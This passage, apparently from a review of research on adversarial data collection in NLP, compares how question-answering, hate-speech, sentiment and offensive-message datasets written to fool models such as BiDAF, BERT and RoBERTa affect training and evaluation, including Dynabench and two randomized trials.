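| BiDAF | against BiDAF | 20.9 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 28.7 |
| BiDAF | against BERT | 19.8 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 28.3 |
| BiDAF | against RoBERTa | 20.2 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
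| BERT | SQuAD | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
| BERT | against BiDAF | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 69.8 |
| BERT | against BERT | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 65.7 |
| BERT | against RoBERTa | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 | 47.4 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| RoBERTa | against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| RoBERTa | against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
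| RoBERTa | against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

BERT and RoBERTa learned to answer ordinary questions from adversarial ones, but less well when those were written against a stronger model. On SQuAD, RoBERTa scored 82.8% after training on ordinary questions, 80.0% after training on questions written against BiDAF, and 72.1% after training on questions written against RoBERTa. Natural Questions is the fairer test, because SQuAD's test questions favour models trained on SQuAD. On Natural Questions, training on the questions written against BiDAF gave slightly higher scores than training on SQuAD. Training on those written against RoBERTa lowered BERT's score by about six points and RoBERTa's by about one, which is within the noise.

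Bartolo and colleagues suggested that the decline occurs either because a stronger target model makes the questions less like ordinary ones, or because BERT and RoBERTa cannot learn everything such difficult questions offer. If the second explanation is right, a better model would learn more from them. Bad answers in the unchecked training data may also contribute, though their share probably rose by only about five percentage points between the weakest target and the strongest.

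The decline disappears if ordinary questions stay in the training data. The F1 scores below are for RoBERTa trained on all 87,599 SQuAD questions, alone or with adversarial questions added.

| Training data | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| SQuAD + against BiDAF | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| SQuAD + against BERT | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
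| SQuAD + against RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD + all three | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| (Human score) | | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Questions written against stronger models made slightly better training data when combined with SQuAD, but without SQuAD, those written against the weakest model had been the best or nearly the best on almost every test. The researchers suspected that a model trained only on questions written against RoBERTa overfits to them, and that adding many ordinary examples prevents this.

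Adversarial questions also raised RoBERTa's score more per question than ordinary ones did, by a wide margin on the questions written against RoBERTa and a much smaller one on those written against BiDAF. On the RoBERTa questions, going from 10,000 to 87,599 SQuAD questions raised the score by 4.6 points, and adding 10,000 adversarial ones raised it by another 16 to 19. This test favors the adversarial data because it contains only questions that a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa had failed. On the BiDAF questions, which were not selected because RoBERTa failed them, the extra 77,599 SQuAD questions raised the score by 10.5 points and the 10,000 adversarial ones by about 5 to 6.

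### Weak targets and strong learners

The other main finding is that questions written against a weak model can train a stronger one about as well as questions written against the stronger model itself. On questions written against it, RoBERTa scored 22.1% after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions and 41.0% after training on other questions written against it. Training on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model with a different design, gave 39.9%, which is 94% of the gain, and the remaining difference is within the noise. BERT scored marginally higher on its own test after training on BiDAF's questions than after training on those written against BERT.

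One plausible reason is that writers had to give up word matching to beat even BiDAF, and that this change produced most of the benefit. If so, a weak target that takes little compute is enough to get most of the benefit, and writers beat it more often with questions that other people can answer. The result also fits the outside tests. On DROP, training on questions written against BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score from 39.4% to 55.4%. Bartolo and colleagues offered comparison questions as an explanation, since these made up 60% of their DROP sample and were more common in the questions written against BiDAF than in the other two sets. But comparisons can explain only a small part of this gain, because training on the questions written against BERT, of which 1% were comparisons, raised RoBERTa's score to 52.6%.

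The weak model, BiDAF, did not improve in the same way. After training on the questions that had fooled it, it scored 11.6% on its own test, compared with 15.7% after training on SQuAD. On ordinary SQuAD questions, its score fell from 54.3% to about 20% when it was trained on any of the adversarial sets instead. Adding the full SQuAD data helped, but even when trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, BiDAF reached only 27.0% on the questions written against it. A model therefore cannot always learn from questions that expose its errors.

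Tests written against weaker models also go out of date sooner. RoBERTa trained on all the data came within five points of people on the questions written against BiDAF, but was still 21 points behind on those written against RoBERTa. BERT, trained on the same data, beat RoBERTa on the questions written against RoBERTa, by 54.2% to 52.7%, while RoBERTa won on those written against BERT. This suggests that each model kept some of the weaknesses that the question writers had selected for. Dynabench, a platform that collects data in rounds, later adopted AdversarialQA unchanged as the first round of its question answering task, where RoBERTa scored 64.35% on the combined test.

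### When the data outlive the model

Research on active learning had given reason to expect the opposite. Labelled data often stay in use after the model used to select them has been replaced, and they may not suit the new model. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) traces this concern to a 2009 survey by Burr Settles, who called it the "test of time".

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether texts chosen by one model are good training data for another, using four text classification datasets. They hid the labels and trained a model on a small random sample. The model then chose in steps which texts to label next, for example those it was least certain about. They trained a different model on the chosen texts and compared it with one trained on a random sample of the same size. The models were a support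 vector machine (a linear classifier), a convolutional neural network and a recurrent neural network.

Models did better when trained on data they had selected themselves than on random data in 60.9% of the comparisons. When another model had selected the data, they beat random data in only 37.5%. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, for example, the recurrent network scored 87.6% with data it had selected, 86.7% with random data, and 85.8% with data the convolutional network had selected. Data selected by another model worked better for named entity recognition, where a system marks the names in a text. Under uncertainty sampling, it beat random data in seven of eight cases and tied in the eighth.

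Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the tests. Lowell and colleagues tested on a random sample of the same texts the models chose from. Bartolo and colleagues' closest equivalent is the SQuAD test, where training on adversarial questions also gave worse results than training on an equal number of ordinary ones, whichever model the questions were written against. Their large gains appeared on adversarial tests, which Lowell and colleagues did not have. Natural Questions is an exception among the ordinary tests, because training on questions written against BiDAF did about as well there as training on ordinary ones. SQuAD's questions and the adversarial ones were also written by different people under different conditions, a difference that a later randomized trial on the same test sets removed.

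The models also differ. Those in the 2018 experiments started with little more than pretrained word vectors and trained on about 300 to 1,700 labelled texts, so a skewed sample distorted most of what they learned about the task. BERT and RoBERTa had already learned a good deal of English in pretraining. BiDAF is closer to the older models. After training on any of the adversarial sets, it scored at least ten points lower on SQuAD and Natural Questions than after training on ordinary questions, although its score on DROP rose.

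In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) repeated the transfer test with BERT, RoBERTa and a third pretrained model, ELECTRA. Across 72 combinations of dataset, selection method and pair of models, data chosen by another model did significantly better than random data in 40 and significantly worse in 17. When they left out the steps before 500 examples had labels, the counts were 56 and 5. Transfer worked worse the more the two models differed in which examples they would have picked and in what order, although the correlation was weak, between −0.11 and −0.38 depending on the dataset. The selection method affected this difference more than the choice of models did. *Towards Efficient Active Learning in NLP via Pretrained Representations* (2024) also found that data chosen with either BERT or RoBERTa could train the other.

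How examples are chosen or written probably matters too. An uncertainty criterion picks texts near one model's decision boundary, the line between the classes it assigns, and another model's boundary may be elsewhere. A writer sees only the target model's answers and looks for something hard to read, such as a paraphrase or an inference. Such questions are hard for other models too. RoBERTa, trained on all of SQuAD, scored 86.3% on SQuAD and 64.3% on the questions written against BiDAF, even though those questions weren't written to fool it.

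Results on data selection with current language models are similarly mixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, found that weak and strong language models largely agree on which instructions are difficult, so a small model can choose training data for a larger one. *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (2024) reports that a model with 350 million parameters picked hard examples for one with 13 billion, which then did at least as well as when trained on the full dataset. Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026), in *σTransfer*, proved that two sufficiently wide networks that differ only in width will choose the same data to label if training follows certain scaling rules and one choice is clearly best.

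Models from different families agree less reliably on single examples. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026), a selection made for a Qwen model gave a Llama model no significant advantage over a stratified sample. Keeping the mixture chosen for Qwen but recalculating the value of each example on Llama made the advantage significant. Preference data shows a similar pattern. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) trained two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA and Qwen, on preference pairs generated by each other. Both improved on their starting point, but a model's own pairs tended to help it more.

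## Dynabench and the rounds on abuse, hate speech and sentiment

Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA began as separate projects, and each later supplied the opening rounds of a task on Dynabench, an open-source website for collecting data against live models. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) introduced the platform in *Dynabench*. They hypothesized that the field would progress faster if researchers evaluated models and collected data dynamically, with people and models in the loop, instead of relying on fixed datasets. The first version supported adversarial collection because its designers cared more about how a system behaves in the worst case than on average, especially in critical uses.

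The other two of the first four tasks were sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the sentiment task in detail, and *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) does the same for hate speech.

### How a round runs

Rounds on Dynabench follow the usual cycle of writing, checking and retraining. The researchers who own a task supply the target models and any passages to write about. The writers can be volunteers on the website or paid workers from Mechanical Turk. They can see the model's predictions and which words most influenced those predictions, and can explain why the label is right and why the model might have failed.

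| Task | Verified error rate | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.9% | 41,255 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 35.0% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Question answering | 33.7% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Natural language inference | 33.2% | 170,294 | 4 |

These error rates are hard to reconcile with the projects' own figures. Kiela and colleagues define the rate as verified errors divided by all examples. The NLI figure should then be near 10%, because Adversarial NLI supplied all but about 1,000 of the examples and contained roughly 16,100 verified errors. Potts and colleagues put the writers' success rate at about 19% for the same 19,975 sentences, and Vidgen and colleagues give 36.6% for the same 41,255 entries. The lower figures still support the claim that models failed often, but the table does not reliably show how often.

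### Objections and answers

Kiela and colleagues listed the main objections themselves. The first was that adversarial writing produces unnatural data. They agreed that this was a risk and cited the question answering result in which training on adversarial questions alone lowered scores on ordinary ones. They proposed training and testing on a mix of adversarial and ordinary data, preferably ordinary data that people had produced for their own reasons.

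Writers might also focus on the newest model's weaknesses while that model forgets lessons from earlier rounds. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommended testing on every round, perhaps with less weight on old ones, and on any good fixed test set. They expected writers to expose and repair every bias "in the limit", but four rounds are too few to confirm this.

Another worry was that the data would depend too much on the target model. The new NLI round already used two target models with different architectures. Kiela and colleagues had no answer for future models beyond assuming that several good current models together approximate the true difficulties of a task well enough, and they acknowledged that nothing guaranteed this.

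Changing benchmarks also make results hard to compare. Kiela and colleagues pointed out that the yearly machine translation competitions use new test sets, and that nobody expects a score from 2014 to match one from 2016. The analogy is incomplete, because the organisers of those competitions do not choose test sentences based on a particular competitor's errors. A score on an adversarial round depends on the target model as well as the difficulty of the task.

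The platform's first tasks all had answers that people could mark right or wrong. For systems that generate text, Kiela and colleagues suggested turning the task into multiple choice or asking the writer whether the output was good enough. The second option replaces an outside check with the judgement of the writer, who has an incentive to find fault.

The last objection was that adversarial examples cost more. A checked example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, and the price should rise as models become harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues called the extra expense a bet that adversarial benchmarks would last longer. Adversarial NLI is still used in 2026, which suggests they were right about test data, at least in that case.

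### Dynatask and the move to MLCommons

Adding a task to the early platform took months of programming. *Dynatask*, by Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), replaced this with a short configuration file that specifies the inputs, outputs and scoring. The software uses this file to build the pages for writing and checking examples. Under one scoring option, the writer judges whether the model was correct. By then, the platform had hosted 24 tasks and 38 rounds of collection, and 5,595 crowd workers had contributed to 559,229 examples. New tasks included answering questions about images and detecting hateful messages that use emoji. A translation competition covering over 10,000 language pairs used only the leaderboard and model hosting, and collected no data on the site.

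Facebook handed the platform to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its hardware benchmarks, and Facebook Research's *Dynabench* repository now directs contributors to MLCommons. Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* describes competitions in 2023 that kept their leaderboards on Dynabench. The BabyLM Challenge, in which teams train language models on small amounts of text, also kept its leaderboard there, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* lists goals including better support for experiments with large language models, three new tasks a year and sustainable funding.

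In mid-2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still named Dynabench as the platform behind the group's benchmarks and listed dynamic adversarial data collection among its approaches. There is little public sign of new adversarial rounds on the site in 2025 or 2026, but researchers still cite the idea. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) calls Dynabench the "clearest precedent" for benchmarks that update themselves from the failures of robots and simulated agents.

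### Offensive messages, with a control group

The dialogue safety project of Dinan and colleagues predates Dynabench and is the only one of the three series here with a control group trained on standard data. Its two classifiers were both trained on public comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One was also trained on the 3,000 adversarial messages from the three rounds, and the other on 3,000 standard messages. Both training sets also included the same kind of harmless chat, with nine safe messages for every offensive one.

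The adversarially trained classifier had a higher F1 on adversarial messages and a lower F1 on standard ones. Readers can work out the counts behind those scores from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier's training data | Standard offensive messages caught (of 300) | Adversarial offensive messages caught (of 300) | Safe messages wrongly flagged (of 2,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 174 | 0 (by design) | 37 |
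| + 3,000 standard messages | 256 | 86 | 26 |
| + 3,000 adversarial messages | 275 | 195 | 82 |

Adversarial training more than doubled the number of adversarial messages the classifier caught, and slightly increased the number of standard ones it caught. Its F1 on standard messages fell only because false alarms tripled. The researchers tuned each classifier's threshold on the kind of data it was trained on, which may explain part of the increase, since a classifier that flags more readily scores better on adversarial data. False alarms would matter more in ordinary chat, where offensive messages are rarer than in this test, in which they make up a tenth of the total.

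The writers in this project attacked only the original classifier and the adversarially retrained ones. They had two tries for each point and could score up to five. Their average score fell from 4.56 in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. The original classifier flagged 17% of all the messages they submitted in round 3, and the one retrained on two rounds flagged 81%. Retraining made the classifier harder to fool. But the writers never attacked a classifier trained on standard messages, so the experiment cannot show how much of that resistance 3,000 standard messages would have provided.

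A small sample suggests that some of the benefit of adversarial data carried over to later attacks. On the 100 offensive test messages from round 3, a classifier with 1,000 standard messages in its training data caught 7, and one with 1,000 adversarial messages from round 1 caught 22. Neither had seen any round 3 data. A classifier with all 3,000 standard messages caught 8. The round 3 target had trained on the same adversarial messages as the second classifier, so the selection of test messages probably worked against the second classifier.

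Dinan and colleagues then let workers reply within a conversation, with the best classifier from the earlier rounds as a target. The average score rose again, to 2.89. Three rounds of single messages had not prepared the classifier for offence that depends on context, such as the reply "reading the menu doesnt count", which is insulting only because the other person has just said that they love to read.

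### Hate speech over four rounds

Vidgen and colleagues hired and trained 20 annotators and paid them £16 an hour. Between September 2020 and January 2021, the annotators wrote 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful, and tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier into passing hateful text or flagging harmless text. The first version of the classifier was trained on 468,928 entries from eleven existing datasets.

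From round 2, each hateful entry also had labels for the group it attacked and the type of hate: derogation, threats, dehumanisation, support for hateful organisations or people, or animosity (implied abuse). Animosity was harder to detect than threats, with an error rate of 46.4% compared with 18.2%.

Half of the entries in rounds 2 to 4 were contrast pairs, also called perturbations. An annotator took an existing entry and changed it just enough to reverse the label, for instance by negating an attack on a group or directing it at "the local council". The annotators wrote these without seeing the model's predictions.

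| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What writers worked from | Own ideas | List of known weaknesses | Real hateful posts | Real posts about one assigned group |
| Entries | 11,157 | 9,996 | 9,950 | 10,152 |
| Fooled the target | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Hateful entries missed | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| Harmless entries flagged | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
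| Agreement among checkers (alpha) | | 0.815 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

(The paper's text swaps the two kinds of error, but only the version in its table, used here, adds up to the totals.)

Vidgen and colleagues read the falling error rate as a sign of better models. Retraining probably doesn't explain all of the biggest drop, between rounds 1 and 2. In round 2, half of the entries became contrast pairs, and their writers got no feedback on whether they had fooled the model. The round 1 model had also been trained on datasets that mixed hate with general toxicity, so some of its errors may come from a different definition of hate. The rate did not change between rounds 3 and 4, though writers had more experience by then and the researchers had given them a harder task.

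Macro-F1 scores on each round's test set are more informative. With round 1 data added, the classifier scored 90.2 on round 1, up from 44.8, but only 60.9 on round 4. Adding round 2 data raised the round 4 score to 74.8. Round 3 data added about one more point, little more than the variation between training runs.

Surprisingly, a classifier trained only on round 2 scored higher on the round 4 test (74.9) than one trained only on round 4 (69.6), whereas in Adversarial NLI the largest gains on a round came from that round's own data. The list of known weaknesses in round 2 may have produced a wider range of useful examples. The round 2 labels may also have been cleaner. Alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when checkers always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance, was much higher in round 2 than later.

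The one outside test was HateCheck, a set of 3,728 entries that covers 29 abilities, such as recognising that someone is quoting hate to criticise it. The first target scored 60%, below the 69% it would have got by calling everything hateful. The final target scored 95%, including 93% on the harmless entries. Perspective, the best of four earlier systems on this test, scored 77%. Two of the researchers had also helped build HateCheck, and the list of weaknesses that writers used in round 2 covers similar faults. Vidgen and colleagues found only 21 matching entries, so copying cannot explain the gain, but the test was not fully independent of the training data.

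The project had no control group. Its baseline was a model trained on older datasets, so the experiment does not show whether 20 trained annotators writing the same number of entries without a target model would have done as well.

### Sentiment, and a sentence to edit

DynaSent has 121,634 sentences labelled positive, negative or neutral, most of which were not written for the project. In round 1, Potts and colleagues took sentences from Yelp reviews. For half of these, a RoBERTa classifier's prediction conflicted with the reviewer's star rating, such as a positive prediction for a sentence from a one-star review. Five crowd workers then labelled each sentence. This resembles adversarial filtering, except that people supplied new labels. The classifier disagreed with the majority label on 47% of the sentences.

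For round 2, the researchers retrained the classifier and put it on Dynabench. They expected that writers given no starting text would each find a trick and repeat it, creating annotation artifacts. So they ran small pilots of two conditions, one in which workers wrote sentences from scratch and one in which they started from a real Yelp sentence and could change it as much as they liked.

In the second condition, some workers changed a few words of the sentence they received and others rewrote nearly all of it, but hardly anyone ignored it or submitted it unchanged. Their sentences were longer than those written from scratch and used a much larger vocabulary, and on both measures they were closer to the natural sentences of round 1. Dozens of the sentences written from scratch used the same trick of attributing an opinion to other people and then denying it, as in "They said it would be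 great, but they were wrong". Potts and colleagues dropped the from-scratch condition, kept its sentences only as marked training data, and built the round 2 test set entirely from edited sentences.

The evidence that the edited sentences are natural is weaker than it looks, because the starting sentences and the round 1 sentences both came from Yelp. A worker who changes three words of a review will produce something about as long as a review, with a reviewer's vocabulary. The larger vocabulary and less frequent repetition are better reasons to prefer the edited sentences. The pilots did not test whether training on edited sentences makes a classifier more robust than training on sentences written from scratch.

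The retrained classifier was also harder to fool. Workers fooled it about 19% of the time. The 47% rate from round 1 is only loosely comparable because workers did not write sentences in that round. Some workers misunderstood the goal, and many wrote sentences with mixed sentiment, a label that checkers could choose but the classifier could not predict.

Training on round 1 of DynaSent raised the macro-F1 on that round's test set from 33.3 to 81.4, compared with a conservative human estimate of 88.0. Potts and colleagues had chosen the test set so that the first classifier would score at chance, so part of the rise may have come from using a different classifier. On outside test sets, the score fell from 79.7 to 73.1 for Yelp reviews and from 76.6 to 72.5 for Amazon reviews, but stayed at about 72 for movie reviews. Potts and colleagues attributed the drop to their stricter definition of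 neutral, which excludes the mixed feelings common in three-star reviews. They had also cut the Yelp and Amazon training data from 3.65 million reviews to 490,000, which could also have lowered the scores. A control model trained on the reduced reviews without DynaSent would have separated the two explanations.

### Keeping attacks varied and realistic

| | Dinan and colleagues | Vidgen and colleagues | Potts and colleagues |
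|---|---|---|---|
| Control group with standard data | Yes | No | No |
| Main guard against narrow attacks | A topic for half of the messages | Ban on templates, real posts, contrast pairs | A real sentence to edit |
| Test of that guard | None | None on its own | Pilot that compared the texts |

The dialogue project had the lightest safeguard. Half the time, the interface suggested one of 1,365 topics, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, and the writer had to say something offensive about it.

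In round 2 of data collection by Vidgen and colleagues, annotators entered many copies of the same sentence with only the name of the group changed, partly to cover every group and partly because a sentence that had fooled the model once would probably do so again. The researchers banned such templates, which a retrained model learns easily. Some annotators had also written implausible sentences to fit the list of weaknesses, so from round 3 annotators worked from real posts and made at least one substantial change to each.

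Contrast pairs make repetition less harmful, though they do not make the attacks more varied. If a writer keeps using the same phrase, a contrast pair puts that phrase in both a hateful and a harmless entry, so the phrase alone no longer predicts the label. This depends on annotators who can reverse a label with a small, natural change, which the researchers warned takes extra training.

Even these measures did not remove the annotators' writing habits from the data. When Vidgen and colleagues withheld some annotators' entries from training, the model scored lower on them. From then on, about half of each test set came from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

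Editing an existing sentence is cheaper than any of this and needs no expert annotators, but the results can only be as varied as the source text. Potts and colleagues acknowledged that people who write online reviews are a special group. In Adversarial NLI, much of the apparent change in the attacks between rounds came from changes in the genre of the passages, so the starting sentences may shape an adversarial dataset as much as the target model does.

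## A randomized comparison with ordinary data collection

Most of the comparisons so far were with data from other projects, whose writers had different instructions and pay. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed most of these differences by assigning writers to conditions at random. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

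### Three groups of writers

Of the 984 crowd workers, 741 wrote questions. These writers were randomly assigned to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or write ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same passages and received the same base pay of $0.75. Writers in the two adversarial groups also earned $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The rule for deciding whether a question fooled the model came from AdversarialQA.

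Random assignment matters because people who enjoy outwitting a machine may also write more inventive questions, and they would probably choose the adversarial task. In this trial they were equally likely to end up in either group. The groups still differed in the model's live answers, the instruction to fool it, and the bonus, so the trial measures the combined effect of all three, not how much each contributes.

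### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Adversarial collection changes a dataset in two ways. Writers who are trying to beat a model ask different questions, and the organisers keep only, or mostly, the questions that beat it. In AdversarialQA the two effects are mixed because the software rejected every failed attempt.

Kaushik and colleagues built three matched training sets for each target model. For each passage, they took the questions that had fooled the model, the same number drawn at random from all questions written in the same adversarial sessions, and the same number of standard questions, whose writers had no model. Suppose writers in the BERT group wrote fifteen questions about a passage and three of them fooled BERT. Those three go into the first set, three drawn at random from all fifteen go into the second, and three standard questions about the passage go into the third.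 The sets are therefore the same size and cover each passage equally often.

Write A_fool, A_rand and A_std for the test score of a model trained on each of the three sets. The total effect of adversarial collection splits into two parts:

A_fool − A_std = (A_rand − A_std) + (A_fool − A_rand).

The first bracket is the effect of writers trying to fool the model, whether or not they succeed. The second is the effect of keeping only the questions that fool it. In the notation of the selection rule, q is everything these writers produce. The random adversarial set is a sample from q, and the set of fooling questions is the part of q that the model gets wrong. The standard set comes from a different q, produced by writers who had no model to fool.

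Because of the matching, a passage on which nobody fooled the model contributes nothing to any of the three sets, and a passage on which people often fooled it contributes many questions. All three sets, including the standard one, therefore lean towards passages that were difficult for the target model. This keeps the comparison fair, but the standard set differs somewhat from what an ordinary project would have collected. The number of questions that fooled the model also limits the size of all three sets.

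### Gains on adversarial tests, losses elsewhere

Training on questions that had fooled BERT helped a RoBERTa model answer adversarial questions from another project, AdversarialQA. On the hardest of that project's three tests, which was written against RoBERTa, the model gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% after training on standard questions. On the two tests written against weaker models, its lead was 10.2 and 6.3 points. No writer in the trial had tried to fool RoBERTa, so the benefit carried over to a new model as well as to new questions. The model still did much worse than people, who gave exactly the writer's answer to 58.7% of the questions written against RoBERTa in tests by Bartolo and colleagues.

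On ordinary questions the result was the reverse. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on twelve datasets from MRQA, a collection that puts question answering data from many sources into one format, including biomedical questions (BioASQ), trivia (TriviaQA), questions about news articles (NewsQA) and school exams (RACE). BERT scored higher on all twelve after training on standard questions than after training on the questions that had fooled it, and the gap exceeded ten points on seven. (These counts come from the paper's table. Its text gives nine and six, perhaps because it counts only statistically significant gaps.) On BioASQ, exact match was 35.1% with standard training data and 23.5% with fooling questions, or about a third fewer correct answers. The other models also usually scored higher with standard data.

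RoBERTa did better on DROP when trained on adversarial data than on ordinary data, but DROP's question writers also had to write questions that a model got wrong. This exception therefore fits the other results, in which adversarial training data helped mainly on adversarial tests.

Random draws from the adversarial sessions usually made better training data than the successful questions did. Part of the loss therefore comes from the organisers' decision to discard the questions that the model could answer. Showing this required the researchers' matched design, because a dataset of only successful questions has no random draws to compare with.

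This seems to contradict Adversarial NLI, where Nie and colleagues found that verified errors were much better training data than an equal number of unverified examples. But they tested on verified errors from the same collection effort, whereas the twelve MRQA datasets came from elsewhere. Their unverified examples were also mostly failed attempts to fool the model, while the random draws in the question answering trial contained successes and failures in their natural proportions. Keeping the successes is reasonable for a model that must withstand the next round of attacks, but the trial suggests keeping the failures as well for a model that will face ordinary questions.

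### How the questions drifted

Kaushik and colleagues explained the losses by examining the questions the writers had asked. Writers in the BERT group asked more questions involving numbers than the standard group did, and fewer about dates and people. Because writers were assigned to groups at random, the researchers could attribute these differences to the adversarial task rather than to the people doing it. The quickest way to earn the bonus is to write more of the kinds of questions the model misses, so a writer who sees it answer every question about a date will soon stop asking about dates.

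The drift depended on the target model. Writers in the ELECTRA group did not ask more numerical questions than the standard group. In AdversarialQA, answers were less often dates, names or numbers than in SQuAD, which matches the randomized comparison on dates and names but not on numbers. The AdversarialQA comparison is weaker evidence because SQuAD dates from 2016 and had different writers. Together, the results suggest that no question type is adversarial in itself, and that writers move towards questions that their target model gets wrong.

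The mix of question types can drift at two points. Writers may change what they ask, which would show up in the random draws. Selection then removes more of the types that the model answers well, which shows up only among the questions that fooled the model. Either way, a model trained on the result sees fewer of the plain factual questions that fill many ordinary datasets. This is a plausible reason for the losses on MRQA, and it also fits the exception, DROP, which asks for counting, comparing and arithmetic, but it was proposed after the results were known. One could test it directly by rebalancing the adversarial data to match the question types of the standard data, training again, and seeing how much of the gap closed.

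Kaushik and colleagues proposed that writers edit existing questions until the model fails, instead of inventing their own. A writer editing a question about a date would have to find a harder question about that date. Even if writers changed the subject, they would at least start from the mix of subjects in ordinary data. Potts and colleagues had already collected sentiment data this way, but Kaushik and colleagues did not test the idea on questions.

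### A second trial with the opposite result

Later in the same year, a second study that assigned writers at random found that adversarial questions made better training data even for ordinary tests. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) mainly tested whether a question-writing model could speed up the work, but they also collected baselines without one. One group wrote standard questions about Wikipedia passages. Another wrote questions about passages from the same pool and earned a bonus for each valid question that fooled a target model. Each group supplied 2,000 questions, and the researchers trained an ELECTRA model on each set.

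These are its F1 scores on the twelve MRQA datasets:

| Test set | Trained on standard questions | Trained on adversarial questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 16.5 | 36.6 | +20.1 |
| DROP | 28.1 | 43.4 | +15.3 |
| TextbookQA | 31.3 | 41.1 | +9.8 |
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 65.4 | +6.5 |
| TriviaQA | 55.9 | 62.2 | +6.3 |
| RACE | 38.1 | 44.1 | +6.0 |
| NewsQA | 51.7 | 57.2 | +5.5 |
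| BioASQ | 61.5 | 66.9 | +5.4 |
| DuoRC | 50.4 | 55.5 | +5.1 |
| Relation Extraction | 81.9 | 83.4 | +1.5 |
| HotpotQA | 64.5 | 65.3 | +0.8 |
| SQuAD | 84.9 | 85.0 | +0.1 |
| Mean | 52.0 | 58.8 | +6.8 |

Training on the adversarial questions gave higher scores than training on ordinary ones on every dataset, including BioASQ, where it had reduced BERT's correct answers by a third in the earlier trial. SearchQA and DROP account for over 40% of the total gain, but the other ten datasets still gained 4.7 points on average. DROP is again among the datasets that gained most. The gain on HotpotQA was very small, even though its makers also used a model to remove easy questions, so adversarial training data does not necessarily raise scores much on a test built with a model's help.

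The gain is unlikely to be an accident of one training set. The study had twenty settings, most of which gave writers suggested questions. In the sixteen where writers tried to fool the target, the trained model's average MRQA score was between 54.5 and 58.8. In the other four, it was between 52.0 and 54.3, so every adversarial setting beat every standard one.

The groups may not have stayed fully random. The researchers removed the work of anyone whose questions passed the validity check less than 80% of the time, and 1,559 of the 1,931 participants contributed to the final data. If the adversarial task produced more invalid questions, this rule would have removed more adversarial writers and left a more skilled group. The paper does not report removals by group.

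The most important difference between the trials is probably what went into the adversarial training set. Kaushik and colleagues' main comparison used only questions that had fooled the model. In *Models in the Loop*, writers could also submit questions that the model answered correctly. The target, an ELECTRA model trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and machine-written adversarial questions, was very hard to fool. Only 1.86% of the adversarial group's questions were verified to have fooled it. At that rate, about 37 of the 2,000 training questions had done so. For the standard group, which was not trying to fool the model, the rate was 0.63%, or about 13 questions.

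The second trial therefore measured almost only the effect of trying to fool the model, the first bracket in the equation above, and that effect was positive on ordinary tests. The closest equivalent in the earlier trial is the random adversarial set, which usually did better than the set of successes. On this reading, both trials indicate that trying to fool a model is more useful, or at least less harmful, than the filtering that follows. The comparison is not conclusive, because the trials also differed in the target model, the choice of passages and how the researchers assembled the training sets. The scores are not directly comparable either, since the earlier trial's are exact match and those in the table are F1.

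Bartolo and colleagues suggested instead that adversarial data help most when there is little training data, because adversarial examples are more diverse. This does not explain the difference between the trials very well, since the matched sets in the earlier trial were small too.

Because failed attempts were accepted, writing adversarial questions also took little longer than writing standard ones, with a median of 61.5 seconds per question against 57.2. Verified errors took far longer to obtain, at a median of 81 minutes each in the adversarial group and more than three hours in the standard group. A project that accepted only successful attempts against this target would have needed more than an hour of work per question, and the resulting examples may be worse training data for ordinary use.

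### Keeping ordinary questions in the mix

In the 2020 AdversarialQA experiments, adding all of SQuAD to the training data removed the drop in performance on ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues also added their new questions to the original data used to train the target models. In that trial, adversarial questions still helped on adversarial tests but had no clear advantage over standard questions on other tests.

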